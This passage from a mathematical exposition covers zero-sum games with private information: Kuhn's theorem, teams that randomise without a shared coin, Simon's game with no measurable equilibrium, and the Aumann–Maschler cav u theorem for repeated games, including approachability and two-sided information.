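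To see that nothing in between is better, let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that she plays top at the first stage in states A and B, respectively. At the second stage, playing top in A and bottom in B is never worse than her alternatives, so we can assume she does this.

1. At the first stage Alice earns $a/2$ if Bob plays left and $(1-b)/2$ if he plays right. Bob can hold her to the smaller of the two, which is at most their average, $(1+a-b)/4$.
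2. At the second stage Bob plays the column that pays in the less likely state. After top, this costs him $\min(a,b)/2$, and after bottom $\min(1-a,1-b)/2$. The sum is $(1-|a-b|)/2$.
3. In total, Alice can therefore guarantee at most
$$\frac34+\frac{a-b}{4}-\frac{|a-b|}{2}\;\le\;\frac34 .$$

Using her information at the first stage therefore raises Alice's payoff there by at most $(a-b)/4$ and lowers her payoff at the second stage by twice as much. She can guarantee 3/4 only if $a=b$, and step 1 then requires both to be 1/2. As the number of stages grows, the average value falls towards 1/4, which is what Alice can guarantee if she never uses her information.

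Bob can hold her to 3/4 by playing left with probability 1/2 at first, and then with probability 1/4 if she played top and 3/4 if she played bottom. Her total, with the two stages shown separately, is then the same whatever she does first:

| | Alice begins with top | Alice begins with bottom |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 1/2 + 1/4 | 0 + 3/4 |
| State B | 0 + 3/4 | 1/2 + 1/4 |

The two-stage game therefore has value 3/8. After top, Bob plays right more often than left, because otherwise Alice would play top more often in state A. He does this even though, in equilibrium, he learns nothing about the state from seeing top.

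Each type's payoff is still not unique, but its range is smaller. Bob can play left after top with any probability $r$ between 0 and 1/2, as long as he plays left after bottom with probability $r+\tfrac12$. Alice's average payoff is then $\tfrac14+\tfrac r2$ in state A and $\tfrac12-\tfrac r2$ in state B, so each type gets between 1/4 and 1/2. Bob has less freedom than in the one-stage game because he has to keep each type of Alice indifferent between her two opening moves.

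### From complete plans to behaviour strategies

Von Neumann's theorem gives optimal mixed strategies, whereas the strategies just described are behaviour strategies. The proof of Kuhn's theorem shows how to convert a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy.

Suppose that Bob draws one of three plans before play:

- **Probability 1/2:** begin with left, then answer top with right and bottom with left.
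- **Probability 1/4:** begin with right, then play left.
- **Probability 1/4:** begin with right, then play right.

To convert this lottery, we consider each situation in which Bob might have to move, keep only the plans whose earlier actions lead there, and calculate how often those plans choose each action. At the start, Bob plays left with probability $\tfrac12$. If he has played left and seen top, only the first plan remains, so he plays right. If he has played right and seen top, the other two plans remain with equal weight, so he tosses a fair coin. The probability that Bob begins with right and answers top with left is then $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, which is the probability of the second plan.

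The same argument works in longer games. Each conditional probability is a fraction whose denominator cancels the numerator of the one before it, so the product along any path is the total probability of the plans that follow that path. The behaviour strategy therefore leads to each outcome with the same probability as the lottery does, whatever strategy the opponent uses, so it guarantees the same payoff.

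We need perfect recall to discard plans, because there is a single set of plans to keep only if what Bob knows when he moves determines what he did earlier. If he forgot his first action, he would have to play left after top with the same probability whichever action he had taken. The best he could do is the overall frequency, 1/4, and he would then play right followed by left with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. Kuhn's theorem also has a converse, that without perfect recall some mixed strategies have no equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper show that this converse can fail in games where players may be unaware of some possible events.

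In a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the matrix of plans has a value, and each player has an optimal mixed strategy. The equivalent behaviour strategies guarantee the same amounts, so they are also optimal and form an equilibrium. By the chain of inequalities, any two such equilibria have the same payoff and are interchangeable.

Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, describe a general model in which the state may change and neither player need know it. In their notation, $I_t^i$ is what player $i$ knows at stage $t$, and $U_{1:t-1}^i$ are that player's past actions. Perfect recall then means that

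$$\{U_{1:t-1}^i\}\cup I_{t-1}^i\subseteq I_t^i$$

for both players at every stage. Any equilibrium in their model gives the value, whether or not the players have perfect recall. They invoke perfect recall only to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

One-stage games do not require complete plans, because the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities that each type uses, as Wiggers and colleagues point out. With more stages, the payoff is not linear in these probabilities, because the probabilities along a path multiply. For example, if Bob flips a fair coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right", he plays left twice with probability 1/2. If he instead averages the two plans at each move, by flipping the coin again each time, that probability falls to 1/4.

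For computation, Wiggers and colleagues recommend the sequence form, which has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions and observations, instead of one for each plan. Under perfect recall, the expected payoff is linear in these variables. In the two-stage game, Alice needs 20 variables instead of 1,024, and Bob needs 10 instead of 32. The number of variables still grows with the number of possible histories, so long games remain hard. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, use a series of linear programs to compute a proper equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium, in polynomial time.

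### Two teammates who cannot share a coin

Imperfect recall did not hurt Bob in the example above, but it can leave a game without a value. For example, suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails at the same time. The team scores 1 if the teammates match each other and differ from the opponent, and 0 otherwise. The teammates can agree on a strategy beforehand, but during play each can randomize only by tossing a private coin. Treated as a single player, the team has imperfect recall, like the two partners in the poker game.

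Suppose the teammates choose heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The team scores $ab$ on average if the opponent plays tails and $(1-a)(1-b)$ if the opponent plays heads. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so the team can guarantee at most

$$\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}\;\le\;\frac14 ,$$

and it achieves 1/4 if both teammates toss fair coins. The upper value is 1/2. If the opponent is known to favour one side, both teammates play the other side and win at least half the time, and an opponent who tosses a fair coin holds them to exactly that.

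With a shared coin, the teammates can both play heads or both play tails with equal probability, which guarantees 1/2 and closes the gap. This strategy randomizes over the team's complete plans, so the team game has a value in mixed strategies but not in behaviour strategies.

A gap between the lower and upper values rules out an equilibrium between the team and the opponent. If we treat the teammates as two separate players who each change only their own strategy, equilibria do exist, but their payoffs differ. In one, all three players toss fair coins and the team scores 1/4. In another, all three play heads and the team scores 0, and a teammate who switches alone can't improve on this because the teammates would no longer match. Directly opposed interests between the team and the opponent therefore don't guarantee a unique equilibrium payoff when there are more than two independent players.

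The bounds in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) imply that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a team of $k$ players with two actions each can always secure at least $2^{1-k}$ of what it could secure with a shared coin. For two teammates this is one half, so the example above is a worst case. Schulman and Vazirani found that teammates need to adjust their frequencies from the best coordinated strategy before randomising independently, because copying those frequencies unchanged gives no bound. When both sides are teams of $k$ players and payoffs run from −1 to 1, the largest possible gap between the upper and lower values is $2(1-2^{1-k})$, which is 0 for single players and 1 for pairs, and approaches the full range of 2 as the teams grow.

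A team can guarantee an intermediate value when only some of its members share randomness. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies a team of three who win if they match one another and the opponent (the same task as matching one another and differing from the opponent, with the opponent's labels swapped). The team can guarantee a 1/8 chance of winning with private coins, 1/4 if two members share a source of randomness, and 1/2 if all three do.

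If each pair shares its own random number between 0 and 1, the best guarantee is about 0.278. Each player sees two of the three numbers and says heads if both are at least a threshold $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads when every number is at least $\alpha$, and all three say tails when at least two numbers are below it. Setting these two probabilities equal gives $\alpha^3-3\alpha+1=0$, so $\alpha\approx0.347$.

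### Infinitely many types

A firm's cost or the quality of a painting can take any value in a range, so a model may need infinitely many types. The matrix of complete plans is then infinite, so von Neumann's theorem does not cover it. But this case poses fewer problems than the integer game, because each type has only finitely many actions.

Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2008) prove in *Uniform Continuity of the Value of Zero-Sum Games with Differential Information* that zero-sum games with private information have a value and that both players have optimal strategies. A strategy in their model assigns a mixture of actions to each thing a player might know. It must be measurable, which roughly means regular enough for its payoffs to have an average over the states. The result also requires the largest payoff in each state to have a finite average, but it does not restrict how the two players'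 information is related.

Their proof uses Sion's theorem, which requires a compact set of strategies, and whether the set is compact depends on what we mean by a limit. Suppose chance draws a number between 0 and 1, both players see it, and a player's $n$th strategy is to say heads if the $n$th binary digit is 1 and tails otherwise. As $n$ grows, the action at most numbers keeps switching between heads and tails, so these strategies have no limit if we look at each number separately. They do have a limit if we look at averages over sets of numbers. When $n$ is large, heads comes up about half the time in any fixed interval, so the limit is to toss a fair coin at every number. Under this kind of convergence, called weak convergence, the set of strategies is compact.

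Against any fixed strategy of the opponent, the payoff from using the $n$th digit approaches the payoff from a fair coin as $n$ grows. But if both players use the $n$th digit, they always say the same thing, however large $n$ is, while two independent fair coins agree only half the time. The payoff is continuous in each player's strategy separately but not in both together.

Separate continuity is enough for Sion's theorem because the argument varies one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Suppose that a sequence of the maximiser's strategies guarantees amounts that approach $v$. Against each fixed strategy of the minimiser, the limit strategy earns at least $v$, so it guarantees $v$. The usual existence proofs for general-sum games take limits of equilibria, in which all the strategies change at once. As the digit example shows, the payoffs at the limit can then be quite different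 from those along the sequence, and the limiting strategies need not be best replies to each other.

Einy and colleagues also show that small changes in the players' information change the value only slightly. They treat two information structures as close if every event a player can recognise under one differs only on a set of small probability from an event the player can recognise under the other. If payoffs are bounded, the value changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two structures. In general-sum games, such a small change can eliminate an equilibrium without leaving even an approximate one nearby.

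### Simon's three-player game

Simon's 2003 paper *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* constructs a general-sum game with infinitely many types that has no measurable equilibrium. The game has one stage, three players and two actions for each player.

Chance tosses a fair coin, with sides a and b, once for every integer. The payoffs depend only on toss 0. Player One cannot distinguish a sequence of tosses from its mirror image around position 0. Players Two and Three cannot distinguish a sequence from its mirror image around the point midway between positions 0 and 1, which swaps 0 with 1, −1 with 2, and so on. Applying one reflection and then the other shifts the whole sequence by one place. What One should do at a sequence therefore depends on what Two and Three do at its first mirror image, which depends on what One does at the second mirror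 image of that, and so on without end.

The payoffs resemble matching pennies, with One trying to mismatch the other two. Two's favourite action is left, and Three's is right. If both choose their favourites, One's payoff depends on toss 0. Simon proves that no equilibrium is measurable by considering two kinds of chain.

- **Chains on which One mixes.** At each sequence, the behaviour of Two and Three corresponds to a single real number. For One to be willing to mix, the numbers at neighbouring sequences must add up to 1 if the toss is a and to −1 if it is b. Over two places the number therefore rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is a random walk. If the strategies were measurable, some bound would contain the number with probability at least 9/10, and almost every chain would stay within that bound at least nine-tenths of the time. But a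 random walk spends a vanishing share of its time in any bounded range.
- **Chains on which someone's actions alternate.** On almost all the other chains, either One or the pair Two and Three must alternate between left and right from each place to the next. Shifting the sequence by one place then exchanges the set of sequences with left and the set with right, so the two sets have equal probability. Shifting by two places leaves each of them unchanged, and for independent coin tosses a measurable set with that property has probability 0 or 1. Neither set can therefore have positive probability.

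Each chain has its own equilibrium. The axiom of choice lets us pick one for every chain and combine them into strategies for the whole game. No type could then gain by switching. But the strategies are not measurable and have no expected payoff over the whole game, so most theorists do not count them as an equilibrium.

This game does have an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$, according to a statement by Simon that Hellman (2014) reports in a footnote to *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*. Hellman's own example is a two-player game in which, for small $\varepsilon$, no measurable strategies keep every type within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply. It still has approximate equilibria if only a player's average gain from deviating has to be small, because types with a very small total probability can then make large mistakes. *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*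 (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2017) gives a three-player game that lacks even these equilibria. Whatever measurable strategies the players use, at least one of them can raise their average payoff by more than 1/1000. According to *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* (2021), a later game by Simon and Tomkowicz has no such approximate equilibria even with finitely additive probabilities.

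The working-paper version of Simon's article also describes a two-player zero-sum game of the same kind, with eleven states and eleven actions for each player. Simon proved that this game would have no value in measurable strategies if a conjecture about random sequences were true. But the game has bounded payoffs and finitely many actions for each player, so it has a value by the theorem of Einy and colleagues. If Simon's derivation is correct, the conjecture is false. In the abstract of a later talk, *The Banach–Tarski paradox and Bayesian games*, Simon stated that all zero-sum Bayesian games have equilibria.

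## Repeated games in which one player knows the state

In the two-stage game above, Alice did best to ignore her information at the first stage and use it at the second. Over many stages, she has to decide how much of it to use and when. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler solved this problem in the 1960s, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015), they wanted a theory of repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, where an action may reveal information that matters later.

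Their model has the same rules as the two-stage game, but allows more stages, states and actions. Chance draws a state $k$ from a finite set with probability $p^k$ and shows it only to Alice. The state determines a matrix $G^k$ of payments from Bob to Alice, and the same matrix applies at every stage. Let $M$ be the largest payment in absolute value. When there are two states, A and B, $p$ is the probability of A.

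### Limit value and uniform value

The $n$-stage game, whose payoff is the average of the stage payoffs, has a value $v_n(p)$ because it is finite. The discounted game also has a value, $v_\lambda(p)$, by Sion's theorem. If $v_n(p)$ converges as $n$ grows and $v_\lambda(p)$ converges to the same number as $\lambda$ falls to 0, that number is the limit value.

A limit value approximates the value of a long game, but it doesn't show the players how to play when they don't know the game's length. Laraki and Sorin point out that optimal play can depend heavily on the exact number of stages. For example, Alice can't wait until the last stage to use her information if she doesn't know which stage is last.

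The uniform value deals with this problem. Write $\bar g_n$ for the average payoff over the first $n$ stages. Alice can guarantee a number $v$ if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, she has a strategy $\sigma$ and there is a number $N$ such that

$$E_{\sigma,\tau}(\bar g_n)\ \ge\ v-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } n\ge N \text{ and every strategy } \tau \text{ of Bob}.$$

Similarly, Bob can guarantee $v$ if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, he has a strategy that keeps the payoff to at most $v+\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long game. A number that both players can guarantee is the uniform value. For a given $\varepsilon$, the same strategy must work for all sufficiently large game lengths $n$.

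A game has at most one uniform value. If Alice can guarantee $v$ and Bob can guarantee $w$, playing their strategies against each other in a long game shows that $v\le w$. So if both players can guarantee both numbers, $v=w$. Renault (2008), in *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, uses a similar comparison to show that $v_n$ converges to the uniform value whenever one exists.

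### The cav u theorem

If Alice ignores what she knows, each stage has the same expected payoff as the non-revealing game, the one-stage game with the average matrix $G(p)=\sum_k p^kG^k$. We write $u(p)$ for the value of this game. The concavification of $u$, written $\operatorname{cav}u$, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above $u$. With two states, its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of $u$.

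Aumann and Maschler proved that the repeated game has a uniform value equal to $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$. We can therefore find the value of a very long game only by solving one matrix game for each $p$ and taking the concave envelope of the resulting curve. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) illustrates this with three kinds of game, which differ in how much Alice should reveal.

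The first is the game from the previous section, in which the payoff is 1 at top-left in state A, 1 at bottom-right in state B, and 0 otherwise. The average matrix has $p$ and $1-p$ on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so $u(p)=p(1-p)$. This function is concave, so $\operatorname{cav}u=u$. In the long run, Alice can do no better than to play top with probability $1-p$ at every stage, whatever the state. At $p=1/2$ this gives her 1/4. The values of the one-stage and two-stage games, 1/2 and 3/8, were falling towards this number.

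If we change each 1 in these matrices to −1, then $u(p)=-p(1-p)$, which is convex and equals 0 at both ends. The smallest concave function on or above $u$ is therefore 0 everywhere, so the value is 0 for every prior. Alice gets this value by playing bottom in state A and top in state B. Her first action tells Bob the state, but he can't use the information because her payoff is 0 whatever he does.

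In the third game, Alice should reveal some of her information but not all of it:

| | A: left | A: middle | A: right | B: left | B: middle | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Let $p=1/2$. If Alice reveals the state, Bob plays middle in state A and left in state B, and her payoff is 0. If she reveals nothing, both rows of the average matrix are $(2,2,0)$, so Bob plays right and her payoff is again 0.

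Suppose instead that Alice picks a row at the start and plays it forever. She picks top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. If Bob sees top, his belief that the state is A rises to 3/4, and Alice's average payoff is 3, 1 or 1 when he plays left, middle or right. If he sees bottom, his belief falls to 1/4, and her average payoff is 1, 3 or 1. Alice therefore gets at least 1 on average. At $p=1/2$, Bob could hold her to 0 by playing right, because its payoffs in the two states cancelled. They don't cancel at 3/4 or 1/4, and Bob is still too unsure of the state to hold her to 0 with left or middle.

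For general $p$, $u(p)=\min\{4p,\;4(1-p),\;|4p-2|\}$. Its graph has two peaks of height 1, at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$, and falls to 0 between them. The concave envelope $\operatorname{cav}u$ equals 1 everywhere between the peaks, so $\operatorname{cav}u(1/2)=1$ and Alice's strategy is optimal.

### How Alice guarantees cav u

Alice's strategy in the third game generalises. Suppose the prior is a weighted average of some other beliefs, $p=\sum_s\lambda_sp_s$, where the weights $\lambda_s$ are positive and sum to 1. Alice can make Bob's belief move to $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, by drawing a signal $s$ with probability

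$$x^k(s)=\frac{\lambda_s\,p_s^k}{p^k}$$

when the state is $k$. The total probability of $s$ is then $\sum_kp^kx^k(s)=\lambda_s$. By Bayes's rule, anyone who sees $s$ assigns state $k$ the probability $p^kx^k(s)/\lambda_s=p^k_s$. This is the splitting lemma. Bayes's rule also implies that posteriors always average to the prior, so Alice can produce every distribution of posteriors that is possible at all.

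After drawing $s$, Alice plays an optimal strategy of the average matrix $G(p_s)$ at every stage, without looking at the state again. Even if Bob learned $s$, she would get at least $u(p_s)$ per stage on average, so overall she gets at least $\sum_s\lambda_su(p_s)$. The maximum of this sum over all ways of splitting $p$ is $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$. The argument works for any number of stages, so $v_n(p)\ge\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ for every $n$.

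### Why she cannot get much more

For the other half of the theorem, suppose first that Bob knows Alice's strategy. He can then compute his belief $p_t$ after each stage $t$ and play an optimal strategy of $G(p_t)$ at the next stage. If Alice's action at that stage doesn't depend on the state, her payoff there is at most $u(p_t)$ on average.

Alice may get more if her action does depend on the state, but then it also gives something away. Compare the probabilities with which she plays each row in the true state with their average over all states, weighted by Bob's belief. Renault shows that the expected distance between the two is equal to the expected distance that Bob's belief moves. (Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences.) For instance, if Bob's belief is 1/2 and Alice plays top with probability $a$ in state A and $b$ in state B, both distances are $|a-b|$. The expected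 payoff at the next stage is therefore at most

$$E\,u(p_t)+M\,E\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|.$$

The first term is at most $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, because $\operatorname{cav}u$ is concave and the beliefs average to $p$. To bound the second term, we need to know how far beliefs can move in total.

Bob's current belief is always the average of what he may believe next. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and its expected squared steps add up neatly:

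$$E\big[(p^k_{t+1}-p^k_t)^2\big]=E\big[(p^k_{t+1})^2\big]-E\big[(p^k_t)^2\big].$$

When we sum over all $n$ stages, everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves at most $p^k(1-p^k)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $n$ steps with this total of squares have a total expected length of at most $\sqrt{n\,p^k(1-p^k)}$. Beliefs can thus keep moving forever, but the average movement per stage has to shrink. Dividing by $n$ and adding up the states gives

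$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)\;\le\;v_n(p)\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\sum_k\sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)}.$$

With two equally likely states the sum is 1, so the value of the 10,000-stage game exceeds $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ by at most 1% of $M$. The bound can be very loose in short games. In the two-stage version of the first example, the bound on the gap is about 0.71, while the true gap is 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8.

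### How fast the gap closes

The constant in this bound grows with the number of states $d$. A classical version, due to Mertens and Zamir, puts the gap at no more than $M\sqrt{d-1}/\sqrt n$. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, improved this to

$$M\sqrt{\frac{2\log d}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 states, the classical bound takes 1,000 stages to fall to about $M$, while Neyman's takes 14. (With two or three states the classical bound is slightly better.)

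Neyman measures Bob's uncertainty by the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_kp^k\log p^k$, which is at most $\log d$. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected movement of the belief at a stage is at most $\sqrt{2h}$, where $h$ is the expected fall in entropy at that stage. The falls over $n$ stages add up to at most $H(p)$, and the sum of the stage bounds is greatest when the falls are all equal, so the expected total movement is at most $\sqrt{2nH(p)}$.

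The order $1/\sqrt n$ cannot be improved for all games. Zamir found an example in 1971 with the matrices

$$G^A=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two rows of each matrix are negatives of each other, so $u(p)=0$ for every $p$, and the game would be fair if Alice did not know the state. Because she does know it, her total winnings over $n$ stages grow like $\sqrt n$.

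In other games with $u=0$, her total winnings never exceed a fixed amount. For example, suppose top-left pays 1 in state A and −1 in state B, bottom-right pays −1 in A and 1 in B, and everything else pays 0. Alice's best strategy is to play top in A and bottom in B from the start. This reveals the state at once and earns her a total of $\min(p,1-p)$, however long the game lasts.

Sandomirskiy traced the difference to how Bob would play the average matrix. In Zamir's game, Bob's only optimal strategy is to play left with probability $(2-p)/4$, which changes whenever $p$ does. Alice can therefore profit repeatedly from small leaks of information. In the other game, Bob can play left whenever $p<1/2$ and right otherwise, so a small leak usually earns her nothing. Sandomirskiy proved that if $u=0$ and finitely many strategies are enough for Bob to play optimally at every $p$, Alice's total winnings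 are bounded. If his optimal strategy is unique and varies with $p$ over some interval, her total winnings grow like $\sqrt n$.

In a model of insider trading by De Meyer and Saley, two traders each name a price at every stage for an asset worth 0 or 1, and the higher bidder buys a unit from the other at that price. Only one of them, the insider, knows what the asset is worth. If prices can be any number, the insider's total profit over $n$ stages grows like $\sqrt n$. If there is a smallest unit of currency, the profit stays bounded, because the insider has to change the price by at least one unit to gain anything, and such a large change reveals a lot about the asset's value.

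### A strategy for Bob that works against everything

The argument for the upper bound assumed that Bob knows Alice's strategy. This is enough to bound $v_n$, because an $n$-stage game has a value and it doesn't matter who commits first. But it doesn't give Bob a strategy he can rely on if Alice plays differently than he expects. In the first example, suppose he expects her to play top with probability 1/2 in both states. He then never updates his belief and tosses a fair coin at every stage. If she instead plays top in A and bottom in B, he pays her an average of 1/2 per stage forever, twice the value.

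One remedy is for Bob to fix a large $n$ and play an optimal strategy of the $n$-stage game repeatedly, forgetting everything each time he restarts. This holds the average payoff to about $v_n(p)$ in every long game, which completes the proof of the theorem. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) develops a theory of games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, which gives a more explicit strategy. A player can approach a set of such lists if they can force the average payoff as close to the set as they like, whatever the opponent does.

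Bob never sees what he pays, but he does see both actions, so he knows what he would have paid in each state. Let $\bar g^k$ be the average of these amounts so far for state $k$. To set himself a target, he draws a straight line that touches the graph of $\operatorname{cav}u$ at $p$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. (With more than two states, this is a plane or hyperplane.) Let $\ell^k$ be the height of the line at the point where state $k$ is certain. Then

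$$\sum_kp^k\ell^k=\operatorname{cav}u(p),\qquad \sum_kq^k\ell^k\ge u(q)\ \text{ for every belief } q.$$

If Bob can keep $\bar g^k$ at or below $\ell^k$ for every state at once, Alice gets at most $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$. He proceeds as follows.

1. After each stage, he computes the excess of $\bar g^k$ over $\ell^k$ for each state, counting it as 0 if $\bar g^k$ is below $\ell^k$. If there is no excess, he can play anything.
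2. Otherwise, he divides the excesses by their sum. The results add up to 1, so he can treat them as a belief $q$, and he plays an optimal strategy of $G(q)$ at the next stage.

Bob computes the numbers $q^k$ from the matrices and the actions he has seen, and they are not his real belief about the state. He does not need to know anything about Alice's strategy to compute them.

Whichever row Alice plays next, the expected payments $g^k$ in the various states satisfy

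$$\sum_kq^kg^k\;\le\;u(q)\;\le\;\sum_kq^k\ell^k,$$

so the next stage tends to pull the average back towards the target. Let $D_t$ be the ordinary straight-line distance from the average to the target set after $t$ stages, and let $C$ be the greatest length of a payoff list. Then

$$E(D_{t+1}^2)\le\Big(\frac{t}{t+1}\Big)^2E(D_t^2)+\frac{4C^2}{(t+1)^2}.$$

By induction, $E(D_t)\le 2C/\sqrt t$. Alice's average payoff over $n$ stages is therefore at most $\operatorname{cav}u(p)+2C/\sqrt n$, whatever she does. Renault credits Kohlberg with showing in 1975 that this strategy is optimal for the uninformed player.

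In the third example with $p=1/2$, the line is level at height 1, so Bob wants to pay at most 1 in each state. No fixed mixture of columns achieves this against both rows, but the approachability strategy does. Bob plays middle if at least three-quarters of the total excess is in state A, left if at least three-quarters is in state B, and right otherwise. If Alice always plays top, he ends up playing middle and right about half the time each, and pays 1 on average in either state. If she always plays bottom, he ends up playing left and right, and again pays 1 on average in either state.

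### Exchanging approximately optimal strategies

In the infinitely repeated game, the equilibrium payoff is unique and equilibrium strategies are exchangeable only in an approximate sense. Let $v$ be the uniform value, and suppose that in every game of at least $N$ stages, Alice's strategy guarantees her at least $v-\varepsilon$ and Bob's holds her to at most $v+\varepsilon$. Then in each of those games her payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$, and neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. This is true for any pair of such strategies, and the players don't have to know how long the game will last.

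A uniform equilibrium is a pair of strategies whose average payoffs converge and from which, for every $\varepsilon>0$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating in any sufficiently long game. Every uniform equilibrium has long-run average payoff $v$, because a player getting less could switch to a strategy that guarantees nearly $v$. Each of its strategies must also guarantee $v$ by itself, so the strategies of different uniform equilibria are interchangeable. In the first example, Bob's strategy of tossing a fair coin is a best reply to an optimal strategy of Alice's, but it cannot be part of a uniform equilibrium because it guarantees him only 1/2.

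Alice's payoff in each state depends on which line Bob chooses. Where $\operatorname{cav}u$ is smooth, only one line touches it, so her payoff in each state is fixed. In the first example with $p=1/2$, her payoff in state A can be anything from 0 to 1 with one stage and from 1/4 to 1/2 with two stages, but in the long run it is 1/4. At a corner, many lines touch $\operatorname{cav}u$. In the third example with $p=3/4$, Alice's payoff in state A can be anything from 0 to 1, and her payoff in state B falls correspondingly from 4 to 1, so the average is always 1.

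### Payoffs other than the long-run average

All of this assumes that the players care about their average payoff. Aumann and Maschler argued that this assumption suits games that will end at an unknown time and games whose known length is too awkward to take into account. But an investor may also care about how much profits fluctuate, and a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) allows the payoff to depend in any way on the whole infinite sequence of actions, as long as changing finitely many actions doesn't change the payoff. Such payoffs are called tail-measurable, and they include the long-run average.

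They prove that Alice's half of the theorem survives. Her lower value is still $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, where $u(p)$ is now the value of the infinite game in which neither player knows the state. But Bob may be unable to hold her to this amount. In their first example the players take turns, each choosing left or right, and the payoff to Alice depends on who plays left infinitely often:

| | State A | State B |
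|---|---|---|
| Bob plays left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only Alice plays left infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

Let the states be equally likely. If Alice reveals nothing, Bob can hold her to 0 by always playing right. She does better by splitting the prior. In state B, with probability 1/2, she always plays left, which reveals the state. In all other cases she always plays right. With probability 1/4 Bob learns that the state is B, and she gets at least 1. Otherwise his belief in A is 2/3, and she gets at least 0. This guarantees her 1/4 on average, which is $\operatorname{cav}u(1/2)$, so by the theorem she can guarantee no more.

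The upper value, however, is 1/2, so the game has no value. Bob can hold Alice to 1/2 by always playing right, since she then gets at most 0 in state A and 1 in state B. He cannot hold her to less. Given any strategy of his, let $r$ be the probability that he plays left infinitely often if she always plays right. After enough stages, Alice can predict almost perfectly whether he will. In state A, she always plays right and gets $-r$ on average. In state B, she plays right until she can make her prediction, and switches permanently to left if she expects Bob to stop playing left. She then gets 2 with probability $r$ and at least 1 otherwise, which is at least $1+r$ on average. Her average over the two states is therefore at least $\tfrac12(-r+1+r)=\tfrac12$, up to a small error.

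Castellon Koltun and colleagues explain why Bob cannot use his usual strategy. Approachability relies on stage payoffs, which let him correct a small excess at the next stage, but a general tail-measurable payoff has no stage payoffs. He can still respond to the information Alice reveals, but he has to know her strategy to work out what her actions reveal.

The second example replaces "infinitely often" with "more than a tenth of the time in the long run", so that changing a negligible fraction of the actions no longer affects the payoff. The lower and upper values are the same as in the first example, so the problem is not caused by actions too rare to affect an average.

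## Repeated games in which each player knows something the other does not

Two competing firms may each know their own costs but not the other's. In the model of the previous section, only Alice had a secret, so Bob could learn from her actions without revealing any information of his own. Aumann and Maschler also studied the case in which both players have secrets. They found that such a game may have no uniform value when repeated forever, even though every finite version has a value.

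Chance draws a type $k$ for Alice with probability $p^k$ and, independently, a type $l$ for Bob with probability $q^l$. Each player sees only their own type. The two types determine a matrix $G^{kl}$ of payments from Bob to Alice, and the other rules are the same as in the previous section. If neither player uses their private information, every stage is a non-revealing game with the average matrix $\sum_{k,l}p^kq^lG^{kl}$. We write $u(p,q)$ for the value of this game.

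As before, the $n$-stage game has a value $v_n(p,q)$ because it is finite, and the discounted game has one too. Only the uniform value may not exist, since it requires the same strategies to work in all sufficiently long games.

### What each player can secure

Alice's use of information leads to concavification. Bob wants low payoffs, so his use of information leads to the mirror image, convexification. The convexification of a function, written vex, is the largest convex function that lies on or below it. The operator $\operatorname{cav}_p$ concavifies in $p$ with $q$ held fixed, and $\operatorname{vex}_q$ convexifies in $q$ with $p$ held fixed.

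We can find an amount that Alice can guarantee by using the cav u theorem twice.

1. Suppose Alice ignores her type. Only Bob then has information to use, so this is the game of the previous section with the roles swapped. By playing the uninformed player's strategy, Alice can guarantee $\operatorname{vex}_q u(p,q)$.
2. Before doing this, Alice can reveal part of her information and so split Bob's belief $p$ in any way she likes. This raises her guarantee to $\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u(p,q)$.

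By the same argument, Bob can hold her to $\operatorname{vex}_q\operatorname{cav}_p u(p,q)$. Aumann and Maschler proved that neither player can secure anything better. The game therefore has a uniform value exactly when

$$\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u(p,q)=\operatorname{vex}_q\operatorname{cav}_p u(p,q).$$

The left side is never larger than the right, since Alice cannot guarantee more than Bob can hold her to. In *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*, Mertens and Zamir credit this condition to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns and extend their results.

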